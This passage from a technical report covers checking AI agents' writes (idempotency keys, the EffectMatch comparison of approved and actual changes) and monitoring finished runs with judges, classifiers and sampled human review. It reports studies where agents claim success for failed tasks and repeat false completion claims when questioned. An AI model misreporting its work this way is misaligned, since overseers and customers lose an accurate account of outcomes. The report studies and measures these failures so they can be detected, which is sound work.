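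Idempotency keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a caller who has lost the connection should retry with the same key and details for up to 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened. After that, Stripe may have deleted the key, in which case it would treat a repeat as a new request. The billing service Chargebee allows only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. A workflow that restarts the next morning may therefore be too late to retry safely.

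Some client libraries retry failed requests automatically, before the agent sees an error. In Li's tests, these retries reduced the share of runs that did every action exactly once from 72% to 50%. A shop should turn them off for any write that has no key.

### Comparing all changes with the approved ones

A key prevents a second refund, but not a wrong amount or an unwanted change elsewhere. EffectMatch addresses both of these problems by comparing *A*, the list of lasting changes the business has approved, with *E*, the list of changes the action made.

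Suppose that the lamp payment has gone out and the agent now updates the shop's database. Years ago, the shop refunded customers in store credit, and nobody removed the database trigger that did this. The lists would be:

```text
A = { lamp's order line: "delivered" -> "refunded",
      new refund record: lamp, 60.00 euros, original card }

E = { lamp's order line: "delivered" -> "refunded",
      new refund record: lamp, 60.00 euros, original card,
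      customer's store credit: 0.00 -> 60.00 euros }
```

There are three possible verdicts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{exact:} &\quad E \text{ is complete and } E = A \\
\text{diverged:} &\quad E \text{ is complete and } E \neq A \\
\text{indeterminate:} &\quad \text{nobody can establish that } E \text{ is complete}
\end{aligned}$$

The verdict here is "diverged". Repeated changes count separately, so two identical refund records don't match a single one. The comparison must also include values where they matter. If it only counted writes to each table, a refund record for the wrong amount, such as 59 euros, would pass.

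For a database that the shop controls, EffectMatch works in seven steps:

1. The shop's own software works out *A* from the request, the order and the refund policy. The agent has no part in this.
2. EffectMatch ties *A* to one execution and marks the approval as spent.
3. It examines every route by which the command could cause a lasting change, such as tables, triggers, functions and network access. Each route must be under observation or blocked. If it finds one that is neither, it stops.
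4. It runs the agent's command in a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo until it commits them. It keeps the transaction open. Recording triggers list every write to the registered tables, including the writes that other triggers cause. Some triggers normally wait until the commit, so EffectMatch makes them run early.
5. It compares *E* with *A*.
6. If they match, it checks the permissions and records once more and commits exactly the changes that it has compared. If they don't, it undoes them all. In the example, the store credit disappears along with the changes to the order.
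7. It writes the decision to a permanent journal. The confirmation message and any other dependent step can start only if the journal contains an "exact" result. If the entry is missing, they wait.

The journal protects against a crash. In one test, Zhang and colleagues stopped the program after it had saved the right data but before it had recorded the decision. In all 90 runs, the next step waited even though the outcome was correct. Someone then has to settle the case, which is reasonable when the alternative is to act on an unknown result.

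The payment needs a different method because the provider will not hold a refund open for comparison. EffectMatch can send the refund through a gateway that has the only credentials for the provider. The gateway writes the request from *A*, so the agent cannot leave out the amount, and adds a key. It then reads the refund back. If the result differs from *A* or remains unclear, the gateway cannot take the money back, but it can stop the shop's records and messages from showing the refund as correct.

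### What the tests of EffectMatch found

The largest test replayed recorded tool calls on 206 public shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. The researchers ran each task three times normally, three times with a write left out and three times with a write duplicated. They compared EffectMatch with two baselines, one that ran the calls unchecked and one that undid everything whenever a tool reported an error.

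| 618 runs in each row | No check | Undo on tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal runs: correct results | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Write left out: wrong results saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Write duplicated: wrong results saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Undoing on every error lost 21 correct results, because those runs had recovered from an error. EffectMatch's perfect score is less impressive because *A* here was the saved result of an earlier correct run. The test shows that EffectMatch acts on a difference, but not that a business could have written *A* in advance.

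A smaller test is better evidence on that point. For 12 of the business tasks, the researchers worked out *A* beforehand from the request, the starting data and the rules. They then introduced faults by leaving out a write, duplicating one, altering a value or changing an unrelated field. The outcome was wrong in 39 combinations of task and fault. They ran each of these three times, and EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs. It saved all 36 normal runs and 27 runs in which a duplicated write had still left the right result.

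In three database tasks, hidden triggers added, removed or altered data while the command stayed the same. A rule that inspected only the command accepted all 27 wrong results, while EffectMatch rejected them all.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time:

- Without the comparison, it saved all 27 wrong database results and all 117 wrong business results.
- Without the limit of one use per approval, a repeated request had a second effect in all 20 runs.
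- Without the journal, a dependent step went ahead in all 20 runs after EffectMatch had found a mismatch.
- Without the link between the comparison and the commit, it committed a different result from the one it had checked in all 20 runs.

Each fault targeted the missing part, so these results show what each part is for. They don't measure how often a shop would encounter the faults.

The live test consisted of 108 runs, half of them with EffectMatch, across three agent setups and six tasks. Every run produced the right changes, so there were no errors to catch and the test could only show whether EffectMatch interfered with correct work. Three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch initially failed to save their correct result. They saved it when the researchers reran them after making the surrounding software trigger the final check.

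EffectMatch adds little computing time. On 18 tasks in a local simulator, it typically added about 1 millisecond, although that made the tool calls 4.35 times slower. In a PostgreSQL database, examining the routes raised the time for one operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. A customer would not notice either delay because the model takes much longer to respond. Locking may matter more in a busy shop, where other orders may have to wait because EffectMatch locks the registered tables until it commits or undoes the changes.

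### What EffectMatch depends on

Someone has to specify *A* correctly, because EffectMatch checks changes against it. In one of the 12 tasks, a customer has received a phone and wants to cancel the phone case, which has not shipped. *A* has to specify that only the case changes, that the refund is 35, and that the money goes back through the original split payment. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected it. If the shop's rule had set the refund at 36 while *A* still specified 35, EffectMatch would have rejected the correct refund.

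Even a detailed request can be ambiguous. In one database task, the instructions implied nine employees but the last sentence gave the number as ten, so the researchers had to choose between them. They also picked business tasks without open questions and wrote *A* for only three of the 21 database tasks in their collection. Preparing *A* and registering the tables for every workflow is probably the main effort this method requires.

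The system must also observe or block every route by which an action can make a lasting change. Zhang and colleagues tested five classes of route in PostgreSQL and do not claim that the list is complete. A company usually cannot hold transactions open on a rented platform such as ServiceNow, where hidden business rules can change other records. It can still read records afterwards and compare them, but it will miss any change that a rule makes to a table it did not read.

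The greatest limit is with outside services, because blocking the workflow's next step doesn't undo a change already made there. In a test on GitHub, the researchers changed an issue's title just after the agent updated it. EffectMatch detected the mismatch and blocked the next step in all 40 runs, but the wrong title stayed in place. Similarly, a customer would keep a wrong refund until someone approved a separate correction.

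### How long to wait before judging

A check that runs too early can report a slow refund as missing. To avoid this, it has to wait for the longest time a request can take to arrive plus the time the records take to show the change.

Li found that when every late request took effect after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited five minutes got 67% right, and software that waited an hour got 84%. Software that attached a key to every write got 94% right and took a minute and a half per run. Waiting is therefore a good method only if the provider guarantees a short limit on the delay. Otherwise, the shop should use a key, or pass the case to a person if the service does not accept one.

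Agents often misjudge how long to wait before retrying. In 123 of Li's runs with a late request, the agent waited at least a minute before trying again, and the retry caused a duplicate every time. Nearly all of these agents had allowed for a delay in the records but not for a delay in the request itself.

Some effects of a refund take much longer, and the workflow cannot wait for the bank to process it. Once the check after the write has passed, the agent can tell the customer that the shop has requested the refund, but not that the money has arrived.

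A daily check can then follow the refunds that are still pending. Stripe's *Adds a field explaining why refunds are pending* (2025) describes a field that shows whether a refund is still processing or is held up by a lack of funds. A refund that is still processing only needs time. One that lacks funds usually goes out once new payments cover the shortfall, according to Stripe's *Fix your pending refund*, but the shop may want to add money sooner.

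The shop should also listen for later failures, since a bank may return the money after the agent has closed the case. Stripe's *Adds created, updated, and failed events for all refund types* (2024) explains that Stripe sends a message when a refund fails. This message reaches the shop's software without passing through the agent and can reopen the case. Messages can get lost, so the daily check is worth keeping as a backup.

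### Choosing how much to check

Some writes don't need all of these checks. A wrong internal note does little harm and takes seconds to correct, but a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. The more harm an error would do and the harder it is to undo, the more of the checking should happen before the write. If the effect takes time to appear, the workflow also needs a later check. The table applies this reasoning to the shop. Its categories are a judgement based on the evidence above, and each business would set its own limits.

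| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Cost of an error | When the effect is visible | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an internal note to an order | Yes | Low | At once | Read back a sample |
| Change a delivery address | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Medium | At once | Read back the address and look for other changes before shipping |
| Update an order and its linked records | Yes, until the database commits | Medium to high | At once | Hold the transaction open and compare *E* with *A* |
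| Send the customer a confirmation | No | Medium | Within minutes | Check the refund first, compare the message with it, and use a key if possible |
| Refund 60 euros | Not reliably | Medium | The request within seconds, the money within days or weeks | Read the facts again, build the request from *A*, use one stored key, read back the refund and follow it until it settles |
| Refund 2,000 euros | Not reliably | High | The same | All the checks for a small refund, plus a person's approval of the exact amount and card |

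## What agents' reports, model judges and classifiers can detect

Checking an outcome against the system of record requires read access and a precise statement of what should have changed. Teams won't have both for every workflow, so they also monitor finished runs through their traces, the time-ordered logs of messages, tool calls and results. They can rely on the agent's own report, ask a model judge to read the trace, or use a classifier, a small program trained on past runs to recognize traces that tend to belong to failures. Any of these methods that doesn't also check the system of record has to infer the outcome from the trace, such as whether a refund exists.

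### How often agents claim a success that did not happen

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani counted false successes in 9,876 customer-service runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark's comparison of final states passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730.

Advani then searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases that counted as claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", or as admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Advani classed runs with only claims of completion as false successes, runs with only admissions of failure as honest failures, and runs with both or neither as unclear.

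| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The 616 false successes make up 6.2% of all runs. If every unclear run were also a false success, the share would be 9.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels. A run is a false success if the agent sounded finished but the final state was wrong, even if parts of its message were true. For example, the agent may have issued the refund it mentioned but got another change wrong.

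False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. In its false successes, Qwen tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The low telecom figure may be due to the customer's role. In those tasks, the simulated customer also controls the phone and can see whether it works, whereas someone waiting for a refund can't tell for days whether the agent was right. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom is the only such domain and has just 15 false successes.

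In a second set of runs, from AppWorld, the agents wrote "success" or "fail" to a database when they finished, so the result doesn't depend on wording. They wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and other models of that generation, so the rate is for older models.

### Asking the agent how far it has got

Agents' reports also matter because the surrounding software often uses them to decide when a run is over. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model generates, such as a set phrase, a call to a "finish" tool or a message without a tool call.

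To test such signals, the researchers required agents in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. Before looking at the tag, they determined the true stage by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the system. The table shows how often four generations of OpenAI models tagged the stage correctly.

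| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The older models usually lost track partway through. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage the task had already passed, and the rest announced completion too early. GPT-6 Astra never announced completion while work remained, but it often reported finished tasks as unfinished, mostly before the customer had confirmed that the problem was gone. In this test, Astra's "completed" was therefore good evidence that a task was finished, but its absence was only weak evidence that work remained.

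Software that relied on the tags would still have had trouble with Astra, because the model wrapped every reply in JSON, a data format, and the original tag-reading program rejected them all. The figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol exclude the effect of this wrapping. Four other models left the tag out at least 90% of the time.

An agent's report can also change even if its task stays the same. In scripted tests with nine models, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the last step and told the agent that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%. Some models may have meant that they had nothing left to do, but a program reading the completion tag would close the task either way.

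Asking agents again did not correct their wrong reports. When the researchers directly asked agents that had misreported the current stage about it, the agents repeated in all 820 cases that the task was completed.

### Letting the software decide when the task is finished

The surrounding software can instead read the records and end the run only when the required changes are there. Wang and colleagues compared this with two stopping rules based on the model's output. They used 12 two-step tasks, such as creating a calendar event and then inviting people, and ran eight models six times on each task.

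| What ends the run | Agent told it may use default values | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A tag in the agent's message, or a missing tag | Yes | 40.8% |
| The agent stops calling tools and the user has nothing to add | Yes | 53.8% |
| The software, based on the records | Yes | 81.1% |
| The software, based on the records | No | 40.8% |

Under the first rule, 22.7% of runs ended because the agent left out a tag, while only 1.6% ended with a false claim of completion. The software avoided both problems because it didn't need a tag. It told the agent that the task was unfinished and that it should carry on.

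The last two rows show that the wording of that message mattered a great deal. Without permission to use default values, agents kept asking for details, and 59% of runs stalled. The first three rows differ in the agents' instructions and reminders as well as the stopping rule, so the comparison supports the whole setup rather than the stopping rule alone.

A shop should be careful about copying the wording, because the default refund in the lamp example is the full 80 euros. A safer message would specify the missing change and give the approved values. With that precaution, the result supports closing a case in a live workflow when the end-state check passes, whatever the agent reports.

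### How to measure a monitor

Judges and classifiers usually score each run by how likely it is to be wrong, and a person reviews the runs with the highest scores. Recall is the share of wrong runs that the judge or classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that are wrong. For example, if 70 of 1,000 runs are wrong and a classifier flags 100 runs, of which 50 are wrong, its recall is 50/70, or 71%, and its precision is 50%.

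Both numbers change with how many runs the monitor flags, and precision also depends on how common errors are. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong run gets a higher score *s* than a randomly chosen correct run, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{correct}})$$

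AUROC is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for one that guesses. It doesn't depend on the share of wrong runs in the test.

### What judges and classifiers scored

Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 95 false successes and 105 correct runs. Each judge read the trace and judged whether the agent had completed the task, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Five versions of the test varied what the judge saw and how it was told to proceed. One removed the agent's closing message, and another added a checklist.

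The highest AUROC of any combination was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. With the message, Sonnet scored 0.58. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's list of expected actions. The judges seem to have relied on tone. Three of them rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome.

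The classifiers were much simpler. One kind counts the words and word pairs in a trace and learns a weight for each from past runs with known outcomes. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules, had an AUROC of 0.94 when training and test runs came from the same tasks. On new tasks, the classifiers scored between 0.83 and 0.85. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the best scored about 0.69.

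A shop would therefore have to train a classifier on its own runs. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier improved to 0.83, while the one that used decision trees fell to 0.54. Reliable labels have to come from checks against the records, so a classifier can extend those checks to more runs but can't replace them at the outset.

Because of how Advani made the labels, every false success contains one of the chosen phrases, while a correct run can end in any words. A classifier could therefore score better by recognising the phrases. When Advani removed the 30 most useful words and phrases, the score barely changed (0.939), and without the closing message it was still 0.92. So the classifiers were using more than the phrases, but neither result shows how much the phrases helped on new tasks.

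On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier that used decision trees scored 0.95. The score measures how well a monitor separates failed runs in which the agent falsely claimed success from failed runs in which it admitted failure. A judge that correctly called every run a failure, with equal confidence, would score 0.5, so the gap is not strong evidence that classifiers are better at detecting failure.

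### Do classifiers find four to eight times as many?

Advani reports that classifiers find four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%. Precision was 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, and these numbers reveal the share of false successes in each test set:

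$$\text{share of false successes} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{share flagged}}{\text{recall}}$$

The resulting share of false successes is 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or 7%, for the classifier and 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or 45%, for the judge. Both fit the paper's description of the data. False successes make up 7% of all the correct runs and false successes combined, while the judges' smaller set contained nearly as many false successes as correct runs. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct.

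The two recall figures are therefore not comparable without correcting for the mix. In a set with 7% false successes, the judge's results imply a recall of about 16%, still far below 72%.

The larger problem is that the 72% appears to come from the easier test, in which the classifier had already seen other runs of the same tasks. If the scores of wrong and correct runs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 implies a recall of 72% when the monitor flags 10% of runs, exactly the reported figure. The same calculation gives estimates for the harder tests:

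| Monitor and test | AUROC | Estimated recall, 10% flagged | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, same tasks in training | 0.94 | 72% | 50% |
| Classifier, new tasks | 0.83 | 46% | 32% |
| Classifier, new domain | 0.69 | 26% | 18% |
| Best judge | 0.64 | 21% | 14% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 10% | 7% |

On new tasks, a classifier would then find roughly two or three times as many false successes as the best of these judges, rather than four to eight times as many. In a new domain, it would do only slightly better than the judge. The classifier and the judge make partly different mistakes, and a weighted average of their scores raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. That gain may not justify paying for a judge on every run.

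### Run length and other shortcuts

A monitor can score well at detecting failed runs for reasons that have little to do with understanding the task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) used 660 τ-bench runs by an open Llama 3.1 model, of which only 64 succeeded. Counting the steps in a run gave an AUROC of 0.72. Transcript length scored 0.74 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but 0.46 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. A monitor that had learned to treat long runs as failures would therefore give misleading results on retail tasks.

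They also tried a judge based on Mistral-24B, a small open model. It labeled 99% of runs as failures, and its confidence scores ranked the runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.43).

Another monitor measured how much a run's wording differed from that of successful runs. It scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when a different model did. A team that tests such a monitor on simulated customers therefore also has to test it on real ones.

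Naagarajan and Streif had more success with the numbers inside the agent's model. Just before each step *t*, they recorded the model's activations, a list *h<sub>t</sub>* of *d* internal values. They compared these with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* from successful runs:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert$$

Each run is scored by its largest distance, so one unusual step is enough to give it a high score. The method reached 0.79 and did about as well when the simulated customer changed. But it dropped to 0.62 on failed runs with no tool error, which are the hardest failures to notice. It needs access to the model's internals, so it suits companies that run an open model themselves. Naagarajan and Streif recommend it for ranking runs for review.

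### A judge that caught unsupported claims

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, reports much better results for a judge. The study tested three unnamed agents on 12 office and customer-service tasks. The judge, also unnamed, received the full trace and a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether an email contained any API keys.

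One agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the company handbook. The email said the handbook was attached. The judge marked the criterion as not met because the tool call that sent the email contained no attachment. According to Baek and colleagues, the judge could generally identify such cases.

People reviewed about a tenth of the runs. They agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in the Singapore institute's runs and 95.6% in the Korean institute's. Most disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether an agent that never opened the files containing sensitive data had handled that data safely.

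Several differences help explain why this judge looks so much better than Advani's:

- **The question.** "Did the email have an attachment?" is easier to answer than "Did the agent complete the task?"
- **The evidence.** The missing attachment was visible in the trace. When an agent refunds the wrong item, every call can look normal unless the judge knows which item was right. This can't be the whole explanation, because a list of expected actions hardly helped Advani's judges.
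- **The runs.** Advani's test set contained only false successes and correct runs. Baek and colleagues' runs also included failures that are easier to recognise.
- **The measure.** By the judge's own count, the agents met 85–88% of the criteria. A judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with people about that often, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

No study has varied these one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The age of the judges may matter too, since Advani's newest judge dates from 2025 and a newer model might do better with the same trace.

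Even a good judge is limited by what the trace contains. In one of Baek and colleagues' flight bookings, the agent clicked "Pay", did not look at the next page as the tool had suggested it should, and reported that a message had confirmed the payment. A later view of the page still showed the payment form, but the agent added both flights to the calendar and told the customer that the booking was complete. Without that later view, a judge could have said only that the payment was unconfirmed.

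### Giving the judge access to the system

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a model judge should query records or reread files before giving a verdict, because the text supplied to it often lacks the evidence needed to decide the case.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested this on 155 tasks and 516 runs. The tasks covered web research, files and databases, and office software. For the last two groups, the researchers replayed each agent's actions to restore the final state of the system, and the judge could then inspect it with tools. They measured judges by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*, here for runs or answers that the judge calls successful:

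$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Access to tools raised the judges' F1 by an average of 0.13, to 0.72. The gain is clear, but the score is still modest, since a judge that passed everything would score 0.67 on a set split evenly between successes and failures. The judges with tools were GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger models may do better.

A judge with access is itself an agent, so it too can misread the state or miss hidden side effects.

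Where someone can write a program to read the state, it is usually a better choice than a model judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 computer-use tasks. A program that read the application's state agreed with people on 113 tasks, and a model judge working from the trace agreed on 95. The gap was smaller on single requirements, where the program agreed 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%. A task counts as done only if every requirement is met, so the judge's errors on single requirements add up over a task.

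A model judge and a program that checks the records can also work together. In an example from *Agent World Model* (2026), a tool error led an agent to create a duplicate of an event and add a session to the duplicate. The agent's calls succeeded, so a judge with only the trace could have passed the run. The program found that the original event had not changed, and the judge used that result to identify the error. In another example, the program found no change in the records and would have failed the run, but the judge determined from the trace that no change was needed because the system already held what the user wanted.

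### Ranking runs or accepting work

A monitor can be good enough to choose which runs people should review but not good enough to approve the rest. Suppose 7% of a shop's runs are false successes, and the shop closes every case that a classifier leaves unflagged. If the classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 and flagged 10% of runs, about 4% of the closed cases would still be wrong. With the best of Advani's judges, about 6% would be wrong, which is hardly better than the 7% from closing every case without a monitor.

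Classifiers are therefore suited to ranking runs for review. They cost almost nothing per run, and even a precision of 32% means a reviewer finds an error in about one in three flagged runs, rather than one in fourteen without flagging. An organization needs its own labelled runs and should confirm that the classifier beats a simple count of steps before relying on it.

A judge's answer to a general question, such as "Did the agent complete the task?", is also suitable only for ranking, at least with the judges tested so far. A judge given narrow criteria, such as whether a message gave the right amount or revealed an internal note, can accept or reject work when the trace contains all the evidence. The shop should first compare the judge's verdicts with people's on enough failed cases, because high overall agreement can hide poor detection of failures. Judges with read access are useful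 for investigating suspicious runs and for work that no program can check.

The agent's report is most useful when the agent reports a problem, because the shop can pass the case to a person at once. When the agent reports success, the shop should run the end-state check.

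## Estimating the rate of wrong outcomes in live use

Flags help the shop decide which of last month's 10,000 runs to review first, but they don't show how many went wrong. Live requests usually don't come with a correct result, as tasks in a test set do, so someone has to work out afterwards what the result should have been. The shop can only do that carefully for some of its runs.

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, and its staff reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into six kinds of monitoring: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, compliance and wider social effects. Estimating the error rate belongs to the first kind. The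 obstacles listed there include the difficulty of noticing when performance declines, and the fact that the correct answers needed to check the system's output can arrive late, be expensive or never arrive. Workshop participants also wanted baselines, and thresholds that would trigger a review. The report doesn't prescribe a solution.

### Three sources of truth

Reconciliation compares the actions that agents report in every run with the system of record. For example, each night a program looks up every refund that agents reported that day in the payment provider's records. It also checks those records for refunds that no agent reported.

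| The agent claimed | The provider recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 euros for the lamp | 60 euros | Match |
| 60 euros for the lamp | No refund | The refund is missing |
| 60 euros for the lamp | 80 euros | Wrong amount |
| No refund | 60 euros | Unreported refund |
| 20 euros for the mug | 20 euros | Match, although the customer wanted a refund for the lamp |

Reconciliation compares the record with the claim, so it misses the error in the last row, where both contain the same mistake. It also misses a run in which the agent wrongly refused a refund, because there is no claim and no record. The matching works best if every run ends with a short structured report of the order number, action and amount, because a program that has to extract claims from free text will make its own mistakes.

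A human reviewer can catch the mug error because they read the customer's request and the policy as well as the records. But each review takes minutes, so people can review only a sample.

Late signals, such as reopened tickets, complaints and reversed payments, take little effort to collect. They reveal only the errors that someone notices and reports, and a customer who got 80 euros instead of 60 has little reason to report it. One participant in NIST's workshops warned that people ignore automated surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The agent's developers get feedback only through consequences such as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

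The delay also distorts trends. If half of all complaints take more than two weeks to arrive, last week's runs will tend to look better than last month's even when the error rate hasn't changed. The shop should compare weeks at the same age, for example by counting only the complaints that arrive within 30 days of each run.

| Source | Coverage | Delay | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Every run that makes or claims a change | Hours, or longer for pending payments | Wrong requests carried out as claimed, wrongful refusals |
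| Human review | A sample | Days | Errors that reviewers miss, facts outside the records |
| Late signals | Every run in principle | Weeks or months | Errors that nobody notices or that benefit the customer |

Late signals are also useful for testing the other two sources. If customers keep reopening cases that reviewers passed, the reviewers are missing something.

### How organisations check agents in use

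Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% used human review, 52% used a model judge and 42% used rules a program can apply. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share using human review could be from about 57% to 86%. Many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed rates.

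The interviewed teams that used a model judge had it score its confidence in each response. They sent the low-confidence cases to experts and had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. A team can calculate an error rate from that random sample.

### Calculating the rate from two samples

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 runs. Reviewers check 200 random flagged runs and find 100 wrong, then check 300 random unflagged runs and find 6 wrong. Combining the two samples would give 106 errors in 500 reviews, or 21%, which is far too high because flagged runs make up 40% of the reviews but only 10% of all runs.

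The stratified estimate corrects for this by weighting each group by its real size. If group *j* contains *N<sub>j</sub>* of the *N* runs, and reviewers find *x<sub>j</sub>* errors in *n<sub>j</sub>* reviews, then:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_j W_j\, \hat{p}_j, \qquad W_j = \frac{N_j}{N}, \qquad \hat{p}_j = \frac{x_j}{n_j}$$

$$\hat{p} = 0.1 \times \frac{100}{200} + 0.9 \times \frac{6}{300} = 0.05 + 0.018 = 6.8\%$$

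The standard error measures how much this estimate would vary from one random sample to another:

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_j W_j^2\, \frac{\hat{p}_j(1-\hat{p}_j)}{n_j}} = \sqrt{0.1^2 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200} + 0.9^2 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{300}} \approx 0.81\%$$

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.2% to 8.4%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this formula that also accounts for reviewers having already seen a good part of the flagged group. That would narrow the interval slightly, to 5.3–8.3%.

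The estimate implies 680 wrong outcomes, of which the monitor flagged 500, or about 74%, and missed 180. The 180 is less certain because it is based on only six observed errors. An exact calculation puts the error rate among unflagged runs between about 0.7% and 4.3%.

A simple random sample of 500 runs would contain about 34 errors and give an interval of 4.6% to 9.0%. The shop would need to review about 970 randomly chosen runs to match the precision of the stratified estimate. The reduction in reviews depends on how well the flags separate right runs from wrong ones, but the estimate is valid even if they do it badly, as long as the shop picks runs at random within each group. Runs that fail reconciliation can form a third group, which adds no sampling error if the shop investigates all of them.

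The best way to divide the reviews depends on each group's size and how much its results vary. With these error rates, reviewing 142 flagged and 358 unflagged runs would give the narrowest interval, but the margin would only shrink from 1.6 to 1.5 points. The shop may still prefer to review 200 flagged runs, because that finds more errors to repair.

Dividing reviews poorly among groups can make the estimate less accurate than ignoring the groups altogether. Choi and colleagues simulated reviews of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviews split equally among the groups, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points. With reviews in proportion to group size, it was 2.46 points. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. The equal split did worse because most answers were in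 the high-confidence groups, and it put too many reviews in the small groups.

Two agents with nearly the same error rate can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Why flagged runs alone cannot give the rate

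Suppose two companies each have 10,000 agent runs and review only the 1,000 that were flagged, half of which turn out to be wrong. At the first company, 2% of the unflagged runs are also wrong, so the overall rate is 6.8%. At the second, 10% of the unflagged runs are wrong, so the overall rate is 14%. Both companies get the same review results, and without any reviews of the other 9,000 runs, those results are consistent with any overall rate from 5% to 95%.

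The number of errors found each month is also an unreliable measure of how often the agent is wrong, because it depends on how well the monitor works. With a better monitor, reviewers will find more errors even if the agent hasn't changed. If the monitor stops working, the count will fall and the agent will appear to have improved.

### When reviewers find no errors

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random reviews is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

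$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. Finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen runs puts the error rate below about 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 reviews with no errors. As with repeated tests before release, a clean result may be luck. An agent that gets 0.5% of runs wrong will show no errors in 300 reviews 22% of the time, yet at 10,000 runs a month it makes 50 errors a month on average.

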